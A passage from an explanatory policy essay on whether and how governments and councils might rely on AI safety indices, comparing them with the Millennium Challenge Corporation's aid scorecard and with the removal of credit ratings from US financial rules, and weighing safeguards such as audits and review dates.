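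Alternatively, officials could read several indices and treat none of them as final. When two indices disagree, as SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's did about Meta in 2025, officials have a reason to read the documents to find out why. No single publisher becomes powerful enough to be worth lobbying, and one bad edition does limited damage. The main drawback is that officials can pick whichever index supports what they already want. Requiring them to explain their choice in writing would help.

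The EleutherAI critics prefer to drop the total scores and work on specific tools and policies. They see transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, so they would start from the purpose of each disclosure. A law might then require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, or to let outsiders test a model before release. Each requirement would need its own justification, and a company could challenge one without disputing the rest. It could not make up for breaking one requirement by doing well on another. The critics also warned in 2023 that the transparency index would shape regulators' thinking even if no law adopted it whole.

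A list of required practices seems the best of the three approaches for setting legal duties. It is less useful to a city choosing between two suppliers that both meet every requirement, and someone still has to decide which practices to include.

### How the United States ties aid to a scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, the US aid agency, has tied its grants to other organisations' indicators for two decades. Its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the current rules.

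The agency sorts countries into three groups by income per person and scores each country on 22 indicators, from inflation to child health. On 19 of them, a country passes if it does better than the median of its group, so about half the group has to fail however well everyone does. The other three have fixed limits: inflation of at most 15%, more than 17 points out of 40 for government accountability, and more than 25 out of 60 for personal freedom. To pass the whole scorecard, a country must pass:

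- at least 11 of the 22 indicators
- personal freedom
- either control of corruption or government accountability

The agency calls the last two conditions "hard hurdles", because good results elsewhere can't make up for missing them. Under the rest of the rule, good results can make up for many poor ones. AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports that Liberia passed overall, with passes on 12 indicators, despite scoring only 9% for employment opportunity and 20% for protecting natural resources.

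The Millennium Challenge Corporation's corruption requirement used to be stricter. Under the older rule, a country needed to pass 10 of 20 indicators and could not fail control of corruption. A country that passed 15 indicators but fell just short on corruption would have failed then but could pass now. Devex reported that the new scorecards loosened key criteria, notably on corruption.

There was a technical case for loosening this hurdle, whatever the actual motive. The corruption score is itself a composite indicator, which the World Bank and the Brookings Institution build from surveys and expert assessments. According to the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the scores for that year mostly describe 2023. A country can also fall below the median without becoming more corrupt. The Center for Global Development, a think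 tank, gives the example of Mongolia in fiscal 2017. Some stronger performers joined Mongolia's income group and some weaker ones left, so the median rose slightly and Mongolia fell below it.

### What happens when a country fails by a hair

When a country fails the Control of Corruption indicator, the Millennium Challenge Corporation asks why. In *Progress made to Strengthen the Application of the Control of Corruption Indicator* (2016), the agency told Congress that five kinds of change are unlikely to justify suspending a partner country: a move to a richer group, a new method, revised data, a rising median, and a small decline within the margin of error. Staff check for these first, then look at which of the underlying surveys moved and ask experts what is happening in the country.

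Benin's case tested this policy in fiscal 2014, when its corruption score slipped from just above the median to just below it for no clear policy reason. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's board neither suspended nor reselected Benin that year, and the agency asked the government for reforms. Benin funded a new anti-corruption commission and required senior officials to declare their assets. It passed again the next year and signed its second grant agreement in September 2015. The agency concedes that it can't show that the reforms raised the score. If the slip was only noise, it delayed Benin's reselection by a year, though Benin may have gained some useful reforms.

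The agency's board, not the scorecard, makes the selections. The law requires the board to rely on indicators as far as possible, but members also consider gaps in the data, recent events and how much money is available. The agency must send Congress a written justification for its selections. This discretion lets the board overlook a bad number and consider things that no indicator covers.

These have become more important as the programme has shrunk. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office told the agency that it would close, according to CSIS's *Preserve the Dealmaking Capability of the Millennium Challenge Corporation*. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation will survive, but many programs might not* (2025) reported that the agency had survived a review of foreign aid, but that about half of its programmes faced termination. Congress gave the agency $930 million for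 fiscal 2025 and $830 million for 2026. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) asks for $609 million and says the agency has added an "America First lens" to its selection process.

Petrie (2026) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency works only with countries that meet its criteria and align with US economic and security interests. In December 2025 the board chose Ecuador for a full grant programme and Bolivia and Guatemala for smaller ones, and it may choose more countries in December 2026. A country can therefore pass the scorecard and get nothing, which gives it less reason to reform in order to pass.

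### Why US law dropped credit ratings

US financial regulators once relied on outside grades too, in the form of credit ratings, and Congress later told them to stop. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many regulations depended on these ratings, which are letter grades from private agencies for how likely a borrower is to repay. Money market funds, for example, were mostly limited to short-term debt with high ratings, and banks could hold less capital against some securities if an agency rated them highly.

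Then many securities with the best rating turned out to be very risky. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The issuers of these securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. The regulations also gave investors a reason to buy securities with the right rating without asking how the agency had reached it. A downgrade could push many institutions to sell the same security at once.

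The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave federal agencies a year to review their rules. It told them to remove references to credit ratings and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. The replacements took several forms:

| Decision | Test based on ratings | What US regulators use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | One of the four highest rating categories | The bank must itself find that the issuer can pay and is unlikely to default |
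| Which debt a money market fund may buy | Usually one of the two highest short-term categories | The fund's board, or someone it appoints, must find that the credit risk is minimal |
| How much capital a bank needs for securities backed by pools of loans | The security's rating | Formulas that use facts such as how many of the loans are in trouble |
| How much capital a bank needs for foreign governments' debt | The government's rating, under international standards | The OECD's country risk classifications, among other things |

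In the first two cases, an institution has to make a judgement and be able to defend it to its supervisor. It may still look at ratings, but they can't replace its own analysis. In the last case, regulators replaced ratings with another outside grade, so they still needed somebody's classification.

Credit ratings failed badly as a legal standard even though they could be checked against a long record of defaults. AI safety grades have no such record, which is a strong reason not to let them trigger legal consequences automatically. But the American solution depends on buyers who can judge for themselves. A large bank employs credit analysts, while a city council that wants a chatbot probably has nobody who can assess a test for dangerous capabilities.

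### Three rules for buying an AI system

Suppose that this council wants to limit its suppliers to careful companies, and considers three rules based on the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Rule | Companies admitted | What it assumes | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of C or better | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another | Residents worried about the weak domains, and rivals who dispute the weights |
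| At least D+ in every domain | Anthropic, OpenAI | Every domain matters for this purchase, and D+ is good enough | Google DeepMind, which fails on one domain |
| At least C in every domain | None | The council can manage without any of these companies | Staff and residents who need the service |

Under the first rule, Google DeepMind qualifies with a score of 2.01, just above the 2.00 required for a C. With a margin that small, one reviewer's grade in one domain could determine whether the company qualifies. Because those grades are confidential, neither Google DeepMind nor a losing bidder could find out whether that happened.

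The second rule excludes Google DeepMind because of its D for existential safety. The company could reasonably object that plans for controlling very powerful AI have little to do with a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection. The council might reply that it doesn't want to fund a company without a credible plan. Both positions are defensible, but the council should choose between them openly before it sees which companies pass.

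The same domain, existential safety, keeps Anthropic and OpenAI from passing the third rule. Both have a D+ in it and at least a C in every other domain. If the council left it out, the third rule would admit those two but still exclude Google DeepMind because of its C- for governance.

All three rules work poorly for companies that have no grade. The Future of Life Institute hasn't graded IBM, for example, or a local firm that adapts an open model for councils. A rule that requires a C would exclude both, although nobody has found anything wrong with them. If the council exempts ungraded companies instead, a supplier may be better off with no grade than with a bad one.

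The institute also aims to publish two editions a year, so a three-year contract could span six sets of grades. A drop of 0.02 points would put Google DeepMind below a C. The council needs to say in advance whether such a drop would end the contract, prompt a review or have no effect until renewal. A review seems most sensible, because cancelling a working service over so small a change would be hard to justify.

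The council would probably do better to draw questions from the grading sheets. It could ask every bidder, graded or not, who tested the model before release, what happens to residents' messages and how quickly the company reports incidents. A bidder could then dispute a specific answer, and the council could write the important answers into the contract.

### Safeguards in how the score is made

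A government can insist on safeguards before it uses an index, such as publishing the indicator data. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, releases country scores as public files, such as *Control of Corruption FY24*. It also explains its arithmetic, which lets readers catch errors. Its 2026 guide gives one group's earlier median as −0.40 and then refers to subtracting −0.54. The worked example uses −0.40, so this error is harmless. Some evidence behind an AI index would be too dangerous to publish, however, such as exactly how a tester got a model to help with a weapon.

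Uncertainty ranges would help officials judge how reliable a narrow pass is. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* explains that each score in its Corruption Perceptions Index has a confidence interval, based on how much the underlying sources vary. But a range can include the pass mark. If Google DeepMind's score were accurate to within 0.10 points (an invented figure), the council couldn't be sure that the company deserved a C. Passing every company whose range includes the pass mark would lower the effective pass mark to 1.90. Passing only companies whose entire range is at or above it would raise the effective pass mark to 2.10, which only Anthropic and OpenAI reach.

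A right of reply lets companies point out errors that outsiders can't see. In 2023 the EleutherAI critics complained that the transparency index had no clear mechanism for fixing the mistakes they had found. The index's team now gives every company time to respond to provisional scores. But replying takes staff, which favours large companies. The same critics called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game", in which a company wins by hiring people to write documentation for each item. A publisher can limit this advantage by keeping replies short and accepting only evidence about the question asked.

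An independent statistical audit tests an index's calculations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries. Adeleke and colleagues include a statistical "pre-audit" in their methodology for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is useful but not independent. An audit takes time and scarce expertise, and it mostly checks how an index handles its data. An auditor would notice an average lower than every score it combines, but might miss a plausible false statement on a grading sheet.

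Separating funding from scoring is harder to arrange, but the case for it is clear after the World Bank sold advice to governments that it also ranked. The US aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, uses scores that other organisations produce, so the officials who hand out grants don't assess corruption themselves. But the agency then depends on what others choose to publish. In 2016 it thought that reports by the non-profit Global Integrity were perhaps the most useful assessments of corruption available, but they covered only a few countries a year, and there had been no new ones since 2013.

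### Safeguards in how the law uses it

With a revision schedule, everyone knows when the method can change. The Millennium Challenge Corporation publishes its criteria every year and takes public comments for 30 days. Scheduled changes still make results harder to compare. AllAfrica describes Liberia's 12 passes out of 22 as a decline from 14 out of 20 in 2023, although the list of indicators had changed. A government can also use each scheduled revision to loosen a standard that has become inconvenient.

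Any law that uses an index should have a review date, after which the rule lapses unless officials examine it and renew it. Without such a date, US regulators relied on credit ratings for decades, and Congress ordered a general review only after the 2008 financial crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act. Removing the references took years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't finish the main rule for money market funds until 2015. Review dates also have drawbacks, because suppliers can't be sure that the rule will last, and everyone with an interest in it will lobby as the date approaches.

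The people an AI system affects should have a say in what the index measures. For the responsible AI index, Adeleke and colleagues consulted researchers, regional partners and an advisory committee. This is a wider group than most indices consult, but it still consists mainly of specialists. Britain's Office for National Statistics consulted more widely before choosing its measures of national wellbeing. In 2010 and 2011 it held 175 events and collected about 34,000 responses on what mattered to people.

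For an index of AI safety, the equivalent would include patients, parents and people whose benefit claims go through an automated system. Letting them set only the weights, as the Better Life Index does, would involve them too late. But a consultation like this takes months, and the people who take part may not be typical. They may also ask for things that nobody knows how to measure. The publisher should then list those gaps next to the score.

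### What could outside auditors verify?

None of these safeguards would let the Future of Life Institute verify whether a company's own reports are true. There were some moves towards outside checks in 2026. The institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, and it recommends auditing to Google DeepMind and Meta. In its latest survey, the institute also asked companies about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and commercial dependence on them. But it found that companies' frameworks sometimes still lacked genuinely independent audits.

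An audit could turn a company's claim into evidence for an index in four steps:

1. The company reports that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release.
2. An auditor reads the test records, checks that the company tested the same version it released, and repeats a sample of the tests.
3. The auditor publishes what it checked and what it found, without the dangerous details.
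4. The index maker marks the test as verified, and marks similar reports from companies without an audit as unverified.

This would let careful tests count in a company's favor even when the company keeps them private. It would also reduce the conflict between publishing an index's data and keeping dangerous information secret.

The history of credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may not get the next contract. A levy on all developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would weaken the incentive to overlook problems, but it would need a law and a budget.

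An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will give a clean report to a company whose framework commits it to almost nothing. Audits also take time, and companies replace their models every few months. If only the largest companies can afford audits, an index that rewards verified evidence will favour them even when a smaller company is just as careful.

Other disputes would continue even with perfect audits. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's contracts exclude domestic surveillance, but could not settle whether a safe company should work for an army at all. An audit also could not show that existential safety deserves a sixth of the total, or that a company should lose credit for refusing to endorse a ban on superintelligence. If auditors confirmed every entry on the July grading sheets and the grades stayed the same, the council's three rules would still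 produce three different shortlists.
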